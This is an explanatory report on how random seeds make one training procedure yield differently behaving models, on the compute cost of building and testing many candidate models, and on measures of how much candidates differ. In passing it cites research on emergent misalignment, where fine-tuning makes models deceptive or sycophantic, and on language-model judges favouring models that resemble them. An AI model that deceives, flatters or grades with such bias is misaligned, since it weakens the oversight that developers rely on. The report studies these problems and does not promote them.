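# The compute cost of choosing among many trained models, and cheaper sources of varied candidates

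## Why one training procedure yields many different models

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. To train one, a developer gathers examples, chooses the form of the function (its architecture) and runs an algorithm that adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of how poorly the model's outputs fit the examples. Parts of this process are random, so two runs on the same data produce different models. The two usually score about the same on ordinary tests, but they can behave quite differently on inputs unlike the ones in those tests. A developer who cares about such inputs therefore has a reason to train several models and keep the one that behaves best. Doing this with a large modern model is very expensive, so it matters whether cheaper ways of producing several models give enough variety to choose from.

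### How a developer trains and tests a model

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, examined a model that predicts diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, from photographs of the retina. It was trained in two stages. Pretraining, the first stage and usually the one that takes the most compute, uses a very large general dataset, in this case ImageNet, a collection of labelled everyday photographs. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a narrower task, here with retinal photographs from the United States and India. Language models go through the same two stages, with a vast body of text in the first. For deployed language models, the whole second stage is called post-training.

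A single number, the seed, determines all the random choices in a training run, mainly the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Changing only the seed produces a different model. The developer can also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during a run.

Before training the retina model, the developer sets aside a random share of the photographs and later scores the finished model on them. This held-out test measures performance in distribution, meaning on inputs like the training data. But a clinic may use a type of camera that took none of the training photographs. Its pictures are out of distribution, meaning they differ systematically from the training data. Scoring the model on them is a stress test, a test of how a model behaves on inputs that ordinary held-out data do not cover. Other stress tests compare scores across subgroups, such as patients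 with different skin types, or change one detail of an input, such as the gender of a pronoun, to check whether the output changes when it should not.

A candidate is a trained model that the developer compares with others before choosing one to deploy. The candidates together make up the candidate pool.

### What underspecification means

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally strong held-out performance. Let P be the distribution of the training data and ℓ(f(X), Y) the loss of a model f on an input X whose correct answer is Y. The goal of training is to find a model with a small expected loss R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where the average is over P. When the procedure is underspecified, many models have near-minimal R(f). This is a problem when those models behave differently on some distribution other than P, because nothing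 in the training data favors one of them over another, and an arbitrary choice, such as the seed, determines which one the developer gets.

The same paper illustrates the mechanism with a standard epidemic model, which has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data can determine only that difference. A β of 0.5 per day with a D of 5 days gives growth of 0.3 per day, and so does a β of 0.4 with a D of 10, so both pairs fit the early case counts equally well. But the first epidemic peaks with about 23 percent of the population infected at once, and the second with about 40 percent. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, the resulting values of β and D depended on the starting value of D.

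Failures caused by underspecification differ from the better-known kind, in which the training data reward the wrong behavior. In one skin cancer dataset, doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious lesions, and a model trained on those pictures came to rely heavily on the ink. Such a defect should appear in every run, because relying on the ink improves the held-out score, so training again would not help. Choosing among runs can help only when the cause is underspecification, because then some runs have less of the defect than others, or none.

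### Fifty image classifiers and five language models

*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) points out that the normal practice of training a single model hides the problem. D'Amour and colleagues therefore trained many models by repeating one procedure with small changes, mostly just to the seed. They confirmed that the models had nearly equal held-out scores, then compared them on stress tests. They also checked whether the held-out score predicted the stress-test score, and whether the differences were too large or too regular to be sampling noise.

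The basic vision case used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on ImageNet. Accuracy on ordinary held-out pictures averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation across copies of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The copies differed less under other corruptions; with changed brightness, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures was almost no help in predicting how well it would handle a given corruption. Copies that did well on one corruption also did not reliably do well on another, which makes it harder to find a single best model.

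The retina experiment was smaller, with ten models that shared the same pretraining and differed only in their random starting weights at fine-tuning. Their scores spread more widely on the unfamiliar camera than on the standard test. The difference in spread had a p-value of 0.007 in a test that accounted for the smaller number of images from that camera (287 against 3,712). More tellingly, two of the models had nearly identical calibration (the match between the risk a model assigns and how often the disease is present) on all four familiar cameras but differed clearly on the fifth.

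For language, the team pretrained BERT, a text model with 340 million weights, five times with different seeds. The five models' overall scores on StereoSet, a stress test of both picking sensible completions and avoiding social stereotypes, spanned 3.35 points. That range was wider than the gap between the top six models on the test's public leaderboard at the time, even though those six differed in size, architecture and training data. The scores varied less on the sensible-completion part of the test, which is closest to what BERT is trained to do. The team also fine-tuned these five models to produce 100 models, which again had similar held-out scores but widely varying stress-test scores.

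If changing the seed can affect results more than changing the architecture, a single comparison between two methods is weak evidence that one is better. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) makes this point for medical imaging, where claims that one method is better need stronger evidence once the statistics include the variation between seeds.

### How general the finding is

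*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) reports that changing the random seed produced substantial variation in every domain where the team ran its experiment. Later work has found more mixed results.

The main qualification comes from *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), which evaluated more than 3,000 models on pairs of test sets, one in distribution and one out. On many pairs, the two accuracies fell almost exactly on a line after the axes were rescaled. For several variants of CIFAR-10, a common set of small images, the line explained over 99 percent of the variation. Where that holds, a developer can take the model with the best held-out score. The paper also reviewed the vision results of D'Amour and colleagues and called the evidence "nuanced". In the skin-type experiment, for instance, only one of four subgroups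 had a p-value below 0.05, and that value was 0.03, uncorrected for the four tests.

Even so, a line fitted across models from poor to excellent allows for small differences among models of equal accuracy, and a developer choosing among reruns would exploit those differences. Miller and colleagues also found exceptions to the line. On Camelyon17, where models must spot tumor tissue in slides from a hospital absent from the training data, models with 95 percent accuracy in distribution ranged from about 50 percent (chance) to 95 percent on the new hospital. The seed does not account for all of that range, since the models had different architectures and the spread remained after averaging over ten runs of each.

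Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, isolated the seed's contribution by training 1,000 identically configured ImageNet classifiers and subtracting the noise that comes from a finite test set. The standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 percentage points in distribution and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, which replaces photographs with drawings. The effect that D'Amour and colleagues described appears where they said it would, but it is small in this case. The best and worst of 50 runs would be expected to differ by about one point on ImageNet-Sketch.

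The effect of the seed seems to depend on the task and the data. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) compared 172 pairs of datasets and found a clear trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores on some, equal in-distribution scores with widely varying out-of-distribution scores on others, and general failure on a few. In *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of naturally occurring shifts, the average standard deviation between runs was 2.6 points out of distribution and 2.0 in distribution, excluding two datasets with small test groups. Its training sets each draw on several sources, such as several hospitals, which may explain why the gap is so modest. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that starting weights and data order did not affect in-distribution accuracy but changed out-of-distribution accuracy by more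 than 90 points in the most extreme case.

A strict first filter on held-out score can discard the model that does best outside the training distribution. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found inverse patterns between held-out score and performance outside the training distribution on Camelyon17 and on four of five other datasets. In those cases, the model that did best outside the training distribution had a slightly worse held-out score.

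The size of a language model may affect how much it varies with the random seed. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models that differed only in seed. Late in training, the larger models grew more alike, but the smallest never did. The models still disagreed on rare words. The largest model had 410 million weights, far fewer than a current commercial system, and the researchers measured agreement mostly on ordinary text, so the result doesn't show how alike large models are on unusual inputs.

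The clearest recent confirmation that one training procedure yields many different models comes from a small artificial setting. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small language-type models on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each model to work out angles between cities. Each fine-tuning example used either four cities in the Americas or four cities elsewhere, while the test questions mixed cities from both groups. All 278 models finished pretraining with a loss within a 5 percent band, but their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and only 15 reached 0.30. Selecting the 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss would have found only two of those 15, about as many as a random draw.

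### Choosing by stress test, and what stands in the way

D'Amour and colleagues conclude that developers need criteria beyond the held-out score, and that carefully choosing one model can beat averaging the outputs of many, because some of them are bad. In practice, this means training several models and choosing among them by stress test. *Facing Failure to Generalize*, a summary of their work published by DeepLearning.AI, describes building and testing many models as the only way to know which ones will hold up. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) is about finding the smallest stress test that can decide between two given candidates.

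An alternative to selecting among trained models is to build the requirement into training. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) did this in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, for models that predict survival after prostate cancer treatment. They constrained the models so that predicted survival never rises with cancer stage when all else is equal, as clinicians expect, and the models lost no accuracy. This is the better course when someone can write the requirement as a constraint. For many behaviors, a developer can recognize a good result in a test but can't write such a constraint, so choosing among candidates remains useful. However, Jordan and *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) both found that the chosen model's score on the selection test overstates its quality, because part of the score is luck.

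The larger obstacle is the compute needed to train enough models. Coverage is the probability that a pool contains at least one candidate with a given desired behavior. If each independent run has a chance p of producing one, a pool of n runs has coverage 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In Yang and Park's experiment, 15 of 278 models were good, so p was 5.4 percent. At that rate, ten pretraining runs would give coverage of 43 percent, and reaching 95 percent would take about 54. That many runs is feasible for models as small as theirs, but not for a frontier language model.

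Cheaper candidates save money by sharing most of their training, and whatever the shared part has settled is the same in all of them. The formula above assumes independent runs, so a large pool of near-copies can have little more coverage than a single model. The ten retina models show that a common pretraining does not rule out real differences, though it may well limit them. Five cheap sources are available:

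- Checkpoints from a single training run are already there for any developer who saved them.
- A developer can freeze most of a finished model and retrain only its final layer, as many times as needed.
- Fine-tuning can start again from the same pretrained model with a different seed.
- Some research groups have pretrained the same model several times and published the whole set, which others can use without paying for the pretraining.
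- Proxy runs, small and cheap training runs used to predict what a large one will do, let a developer try out many seeds or settings before paying for the large run.

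## What one more candidate costs

A developer who has finished one model has already paid for much of what a second one needs. The architecture, the data and the working settings exist, and nobody has to find them again. What remains is the marginal cost, meaning the extra cost of adding one candidate to the pool:

marginal cost = training cost + evaluation cost

The training cost of one more candidate covers only the training that is new to it, and the evaluation cost covers the tests that compare it with the others. This marginal cost can be far below the total cost of developing a model, because a rerun needs little work from research staff and few preliminary experiments. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) broke down the development cost of a few well-known models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, and found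 that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of it. The hardware share included the experiments that came before the final run.

### From weights and tokens to dollars

Training a language model consists mostly of multiplications and additions, so the number of these operations, C, is a good measure of the work. A common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. When the model processes a token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Some models use only a fraction of their weights on each token, and for those N counts only the weights in use.

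Developers usually train on GPUs, specialized chips that they often rent by the hour. To turn operations into money, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI, use this formula:

cost = C ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3600) × price per GPU-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations per second that the chip could perform if it never had to wait. Utilization is the fraction of that speed that the run achieves. The 3600 converts seconds to hours. For Nvidia's H800 chip, Denain and Wu assume a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a utilization of 15 to 35 percent and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

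At 25 percent utilization, a GPU performs about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour. A run of 10²⁶ operations, Epoch AI's round figure for recent frontier models, takes 112 million GPU-hours and costs about $225 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Pythia-410M, a small open model that researchers often use for experiments, has 410 million weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Training it takes 7.4 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 830 GPU-hours, and costs about $1,700 at the same rate.

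With the most favorable values in Denain and Wu's ranges, the 10²⁶ run would cost $120 million, and with the least favorable, $560 million. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reported cost suggests that large American developers pay less than the middle of that range. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* estimates from benchmark scores that training this Anthropic model took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The formula gives a cost of $81 million for that many operations, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the cost at a few tens of millions of dollars. This is a loose check, because such estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

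The other comparison is with xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. Epoch AI's *Grok 4 training resources* estimates that the run took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips and cost $490 million. Two methods gave the same total, one based on rental prices and the other on the wear of purchased chips plus electricity. Epoch AI also estimates that the run took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, for which the formula above would give $1.1 billion. The estimates of chip hours and operations are consistent only if utilization was about 57 percent, measured against the same peak speed. Denain and Wu assumed low utilization partly because the H800 has slower memory and slower links between chips than the H100. The Grok 4 figures are uncertain, since they rest largely on vague public statements by xAI. Still, $225 million looks like a cautious estimate for 10²⁶ operations, and a well-equipped developer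 might pay half.

### What the cheap sources leave to pay

We can price the sources of candidates on one model, Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion weights and which Meta published openly. Epoch AI lists its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which corresponds to 15.6 trillion tokens by the rule of thumb. Pretraining it again with a new seed would cost about $85 million.

A fine-tuning run follows the same formula with far fewer tokens. One billion tokens, a generous amount for a narrow task, would take 2.4 × 10²¹ operations and cost about $5,500. Many researchers reduce this further with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. LoRA saves a lot of memory but only about a third of the arithmetic, because the model must still process every token and pass the error signal back through its layers.

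Retraining only the final layer costs much less, since the rest of the model stays frozen. The developer runs each training example through the frozen part once, saves the resulting numbers, and fits any number of final layers to them. With 100,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, the single pass through Llama 3.1-405B costs about $180 for the whole pool of candidates. If the frozen part turns each example into 16,000 numbers and the final layer uses them to score two possible answers, that layer has 32,000 weights. Fitting it with a hundred passes over the saved examples takes about 2 × 10¹² operations, or less than a hundredth of a second of computing on one GPU. The result is a classifier, such as a filter for harmful requests, and not a new chatbot.

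A stored checkpoint needs no new pretraining. At two bytes per weight, one copy of Llama 3.1-405B takes up 810 gigabytes, which would cost about $16 a month to store if the price were two cents per gigabyte a month. Published sets of pretrained models also cost their users little more than storage.

### Post-training a stored checkpoint

The storage price understates what a candidate costs anyone who wants a deployable language model. A pretraining checkpoint can continue a text, but it hasn't been trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. It becomes a candidate only after post-training, so ten pretraining checkpoints require ten rounds of post-training. If a round consists of fine-tuning on a billion tokens, each round adds the $5,500 calculated above.

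Reinforcement learning can make the round much more expensive. The model produces its own attempts at a task, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to high scores. Much of the compute goes into generating those attempts, which uses a GPU less efficiently than training on existing text does. Denain and Wu therefore assume a lower utilization for reinforcement learning, 5 to 20 percent in their main text and 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. A stage of 10²⁵ operations costs $56 million at 10 percent utilization, against $22 million at 25 percent. A stage with a tenth of the operations of a 10²⁶ pretraining run would thus add a quarter of that run's cost.

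Some developers have spent well over a tenth. TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier posting record benchmark scores* (2025), a secondhand news summary, reports that xAI spent as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining. If that is right and Epoch AI's $490 million figure covers both stages, taking a stored Grok 4 checkpoint through the full second stage would cost about $245 million, saving only half the price of a new model.

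Reinforcement learning's share was also growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), OpenAI and Anthropic indicated early that year that they could keep expanding it at their current pace for only one or two more years before reaching the limits of their computing infrastructure. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger final runs once it learned to scale post-training productively.

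Fine-tuning with a new seed has the same problem if the developer repeats all of post-training. Repeating only a short last stage keeps the cost in the thousands of dollars, but the candidates then share the earlier reinforcement learning as well as the pretraining, which leaves less room for them to differ.

### When testing costs more than training

Evaluation adds little to the cost of an $85 million pretraining run, but it can be most of the total cost for the cheapest candidates. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated prompts. They fine-tuned each of eight models on each of 13 datasets, with one seed and one pass through the data. Their evaluation was much more elaborate than the training, with 3,202 items covering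 eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception and sycophancy. Each model answered every free-form prompt ten times, and two other language models graded every response for behavior and coherence.

As a rough example, suppose the candidate has 8 billion weights and the fine-tuning data contain 3 million tokens. By the formula, training costs about 32 cents. If every test item were free-form, the test would produce about 32,000 responses. Generating them would cost about a dollar if they averaged 300 tokens. One of the two graders is Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which has 70 billion weights. Running it would cost about $25 if it read 1,000 tokens per response, including the grading instructions, at 10 percent utilization. Testing would then cost about 80 times as much as training, not counting the fee for the other grader, a commercial OpenAI model. The ratio would be higher still for retrained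 final layers, although tests of a classifier are usually simpler.

A developer could shorten the test, but short tests are less reliable. Domingues and colleagues note that most studies of emergent misalignment use from fewer than ten to about fifty questions, so the measured rate depends heavily on which questions are used. They also found that models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways, which a developer would miss by comparing candidates on that rate alone. A reasonable compromise is to give every candidate a short test and only the most promising ones the full test, as long as the short test is good enough not to discard the best candidate.

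Human review adds a cost that doesn't depend on how the developer made the candidate. If an expert needs two days, at $1,000 a day, to examine how a model behaves in long conversations, each candidate costs $2,000 to evaluate. Evaluating a pool of a thousand retrained layers would then cost $2 million, which is too much for most purposes, even though training the layers costs almost nothing.

### How many candidates a developer needs

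Solving the coverage formula, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ with p as the share of good runs, for n gives the number of independent runs that a developer needs to reach a coverage of c:

n ≥ ln(1 − c) ÷ ln(1 − p)

If the share of good runs, p, is 5 percent, 95 percent coverage takes 59 runs. Yang and Park's experiment had a similar share, with 5.4 percent good pretraining runs. If p is 20 percent, 14 runs are enough, and if p is 1 percent, it takes 299. For small p, the number of runs needed is about 3/p. The early runs add the most coverage. When p is 5 percent, the first 14 runs bring coverage to about 50 percent, and reaching 95 percent takes another 45.

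The table prices 59 candidates from each source at $2 per GPU-hour and 25 percent utilization, or 10 percent for reinforcement learning. The rows refer to Llama 3.1-405B unless they name another model or size, and the prices exclude testing.

| Source of candidates | One more candidate | 59 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| New pretraining run, 10²⁶ operations | $225 million | $13 billion |
| New pretraining run | $85 million | $5 billion |
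| New reinforcement-learning stage, 10²⁵ operations | $56 million | $3.3 billion |
| New fine-tuning run, 1 billion tokens | $5,500 | $320,000 |
| Stored checkpoint with the same fine-tuning | $5,500, plus $16 a month for storage | $320,000, plus $960 a month |
| Retrained final layer | under 1 cent | about $180, for the shared first pass |
| New pretraining run of Pythia-410M | $1,700 | $98,000 |

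The last row shows why so much research on repeated pretraining uses small models. A university group can pay for 59 such runs. They can also serve as proxies for a larger model, if results from the small models predict results from the large one.

One optimistic assumption behind the number 59 is that the developer can recognize a good candidate. Suppose the test detects only 80 percent of the good candidates. The share of runs that are both good and detected then falls from 5 to 4 percent, and the required pool grows to 74. Wrongly passing bad candidates does more harm. If the test also passes 5 percent of the bad candidates, a pool of 59 will contain on average about 2.4 good candidates that pass and 2.8 bad ones. A candidate that passes is then slightly more likely to be bad than good, so the developer needs a second, different test to tell them apart.

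The other assumption is independence, which the cheap sources lack. Suppose a single pretraining run has a probability q of making a desired behavior possible at all, and each later fine-tuning run then produces that behavior with probability r. The coverage of n fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model is

q × (1 − (1 − r)ⁿ)

which can never exceed q. If pretraining always makes the behavior possible and r is 5 percent, then 59 fine-tuning runs give 95 percent coverage for $320,000. If pretraining makes it possible only 5 percent of the time, the same $320,000 buys at most 5 percent coverage, and more fine-tuning runs do not help. The price per candidate is identical in the two cases. What a cheap pool is worth therefore depends on which stage of training settles the behavior in question.

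### Whether full retraining is really out of reach

Denain and Wu found that three companies used most of their research computing on work other than the final training run, so a second run would have increased the total by less than half. OpenAI's figures are for 2024. Those for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, come from documents the companies published when they went public in January 2026. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

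| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs | Times the whole budget could pay for them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | 10 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | 4 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | 8 |

Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Repeating every final run once would have raised R&D compute spending by 10 to 23 percent, a large but possible expense. Repeating them fifty times would have cost five to eleven times the R&D compute budget. Even a company that gave up all other research could have afforded only four to ten versions of each model. With that many versions, coverage would have been 19 to 40 percent if 5 percent of runs were good.

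These shares are rough. The video model Hailuo 02 accounts for about 40 percent of the training compute in MiniMax's total, and its estimated cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be about 12 percent. Z.ai's spending figure leaves out hardware the company owns, so its true share may be lower.

The shares also cover all the models a company released in the period, but a developer might want many candidates for only one. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, took about 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations by Epoch AI's estimate, or $144 million by the formula. One more run would have cost about 3 percent of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. Fifty-nine runs would have cost $8.5 billion, still more than that year's total.

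Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. In 2025, its compute was split about evenly between R&D and serving users. If that split holds in 2026, R&D will get about $25 billion. A run the size of Grok 4 would use 2 percent of that, and 59 such runs would cost $29 billion. Those 59 runs would have taken more than eleven months on all the computing capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s.

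Anthropic is in a similar position. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* puts the company's 2025 R&D compute spending at $4.1 billion, enough for about eight runs at Grok 4's price. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that by the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, not all of it for research.

Grok 4 is now a dated point of comparison. Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run in September 2026, but developers often disclose too little for a direct estimate, so there may be larger runs. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of frontier runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, a trend that would take the largest past $1 billion by 2027. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts the record cost in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 and finds it roughly ten times that of GPT-4, still in the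 hundreds of millions of dollars. The newest flagship models may well cost more than any of these estimates.

Total compute spending has recently grown about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, faster than the cost of a single run. If all these rates held and research kept the same share of spending, each year's budget would pay for a quarter to two thirds more final runs than the last. A developer that could afford ten in one year would be able to afford 59 roughly three to eight years later.

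Full retraining is much more feasible for models behind the frontier. A run on the scale of GPT-4, at 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, costs about $47 million by the formula, so 59 of them would cost $2.8 billion. A million H100s could finish them in about two months. Epoch AI estimates that better training methods and data cut the cost of developing an equally capable model to about a third each year, which would bring the 59 runs below $1 billion within a year.

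## How to measure whether candidates really differ

Fine-tuning 59 copies of Llama 3.1-405B for $320,000 is good value only if the copies behave differently. Researchers can measure this in many ways, and the results can conflict because each measure responds to a different kind of difference. Only some of those kinds matter to a developer choosing one candidate.

### Weights, internal representations and outputs

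Comparing the weights of two models is easy but not very informative. Swapping two units in a layer of a neural network, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes, so two models can have very different weights and behave identically. A short fine-tuning run, on the other hand, moves the weights only slightly but can change the behavior a great deal.

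Another option is to compare internal representations, the numbers that a model's layers produce while it processes an input. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys dozens of such measures and explains why they may disagree with comparisons of outputs. If two models give clearly different outputs, their representations must differ in some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the difference. However, models with different representations can still give the same outputs.

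Internal comparisons can also be unstable. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) cites a study in which 146 internal features passed a strict test of statistical significance, but the strongest of them came first in only one of five runs with different seeds. It also cites Paulo and Belrose's work on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features. Autoencoders trained on identical data with different seeds shared only about 30 percent of their features. So a low overlap between two candidates' features may come from the tool rather than from a real difference between the candidates.

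A developer needs functional diversity, which is how much the models in a pool differ in their outputs. The measured difference always depends on the inputs. Klabunde and colleagues warn that two models can look alike just because the test inputs were easy, and that inputs from outside the training distribution tend to reveal differences.

### Counting disagreements

The simplest functional measure is raw disagreement, the share of inputs on which two models give different answers:

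disagreement = (number of inputs where f(x) ≠ g(x)) ÷ N

Here f and g are the two models and N is the number of inputs. The calculation doesn't require the correct answers, so a developer can use large amounts of unlabeled data. The survey lists two extensions for a whole pool of candidates. Ambiguity is the share of inputs on which at least two candidates disagree, and discrepancy is the largest disagreement between any pair. Adding candidates can raise ambiguity but never lower it, so comparing ambiguity is fair only between pools of the same size.

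Raw disagreement is a flawed measure of difference because it depends heavily on accuracy. Two models that are each right 99 percent of the time can disagree on at most 2 percent of inputs, however different they are. Jordan includes a proof, originally by Jiang and colleagues, that the link is often even tighter. Suppose that whenever a third of all training runs would label an image a cat, about a third of such images really are cats. Then the expected disagreement between two runs equals the average error rate. In Jordan's experiments on CIFAR-10, two networks with different seeds disagreed on 5.19 percent of images, and a version trained for half as long had an error rate of 5.58 percent. So among reruns of one procedure, raw disagreement may measure little more than the error rate.

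Jordan also found that multiplying a single starting weight by 1.001, with everything else unchanged, produced 5.14 percent disagreement, nearly as much as changing every random choice. But the later in training Jordan made such a change, the less the two networks disagreed. This suggests that candidates that share most of their training will differ less.

Several measures of disagreement correct for the candidates' accuracy. For example, two filters that label requests as harmful or harmless might each be 90 percent accurate and disagree on 8 percent of inputs. One measure divides the disagreement by the error rate, which gives 0.08 ÷ 0.10 = 0.8. Another rescales the disagreement so that the smallest value the two error rates allow (here 0) becomes 0 and the largest (here 0.20) becomes 1, which gives 0.08 ÷ 0.20 = 0.4.

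The most widely used correction is error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced to compare image classifiers with people. It applies Cohen's kappa, an old statistic for agreement between human raters, to the question of whether two models are right and wrong on the same inputs:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) ÷ (1 − c_exp)

The observed overlap, c_obs, is the share of inputs on which both models are right or both are wrong. The expected overlap, c_exp, is the share if their errors were independent, or a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are the models' accuracies. For the two filters, c_exp is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 and c_obs is 0.92, so κ = (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.56. The filters fail together on 6 percent of inputs, compared with 1 percent if their errors were independent.

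| Measure | Identical filters | The two filters above | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw disagreement | 0 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Disagreement ÷ error rate | 0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Disagreement between its limits | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Error consistency (κ) | 1 | 0.56 | 0 |

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ for two models with the same accuracy. It is the share of answers the second model would have to copy from the first, answering independently the rest of the time, to produce the observed overlap. The second filter behaves as if it copied 56 percent of its answers from the first.

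This reading fails when accuracies differ, because the gap limits how high κ can be. If one model is always right, κ is 0 whatever the other does. Klein and colleagues also estimate κ's margin of error. They draw N inputs at random, with replacement, from the test results, recompute κ, and repeat this many times. For the two filters, with 400 test inputs, κ could fall anywhere between about 0.42 and 0.69, and reducing the margin to 0.05 either way would take about 3,000 inputs. Rare misbehavior is even harder to measure, because if each candidate fails on 1 percent of 400 prompts, κ depends on about four failures per candidate.

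Models with different designs can still make similar mistakes. Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen image classifiers with one another and with human observers on altered pictures, such as silhouettes and line drawings. The classifiers were more consistent with one another than the people were, regardless of architecture.

### Comparing probabilities

Error consistency treats all mistakes as the same. If two models are both wrong but choose different wrong answers, it counts them as agreeing. It also ignores how confident a model is. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, address both problems with a measure for multiple-choice questions called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. It keeps the form of κ but redefines the two overlaps:

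- c_obs is the average, over all questions, of Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o), where p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o. It is the chance that the models would agree if each picked an option at random according to its own probabilities.
- c_exp is p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × A. Here p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and A is the average of 1 ÷ (k − 1) for questions with k options.

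Using CAPA, Goel and colleagues found that leading language models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. They also found that language models acting as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, even after correcting for accuracy. A developer who uses a language model to grade candidates may therefore pick the one most like the grader.

CAPA can make a pool of unsure candidates look diverse even if they are all the same. For example, two identical copies of a model that always splits its probability evenly between two options get a CAPA of 0, the same as two unrelated models.

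The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence avoids this problem, since it is zero exactly when two sets of probabilities match. For a language model that predicts the next token t, it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) × ln(p(t) ÷ q(t))

averaged over many passages of text. The value changes if p and q trade places, so researchers often use the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead, which averages the KL divergences of p and q from their midpoint. Two examples from Goel and colleagues show how much the choice of measure matters. One pair of models gives two options probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, and 0.51 and 0.49. The other pair gives 0.99 and 0.01, and 0.51 and 0.49. Raw disagreement treats the first pair as opposites and the second as identical. CAPA's observed overlap is 0.50 for the first and 0.51 for the second, so it barely separates them. The KL divergence is 0.0008 for the first and 0.62 for the second,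 which fits the intuition that the first two models are nearly the same.

KL divergence is a natural way to compare checkpoints or seeds of a language model, but averaging it over ordinary text can hide the differences developers care about most. Suppose two candidates are identical except on one prompt in 10,000, where one complies with a dangerous request 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. On that prompt, the divergence for the choice between complying and refusing is about 1.8. Averaged over all the prompts, it is 0.00018, which is less than if one candidate complied 49 percent of the time and the other 51 percent on every prompt.

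### The spread of scores, and how much of it is noise

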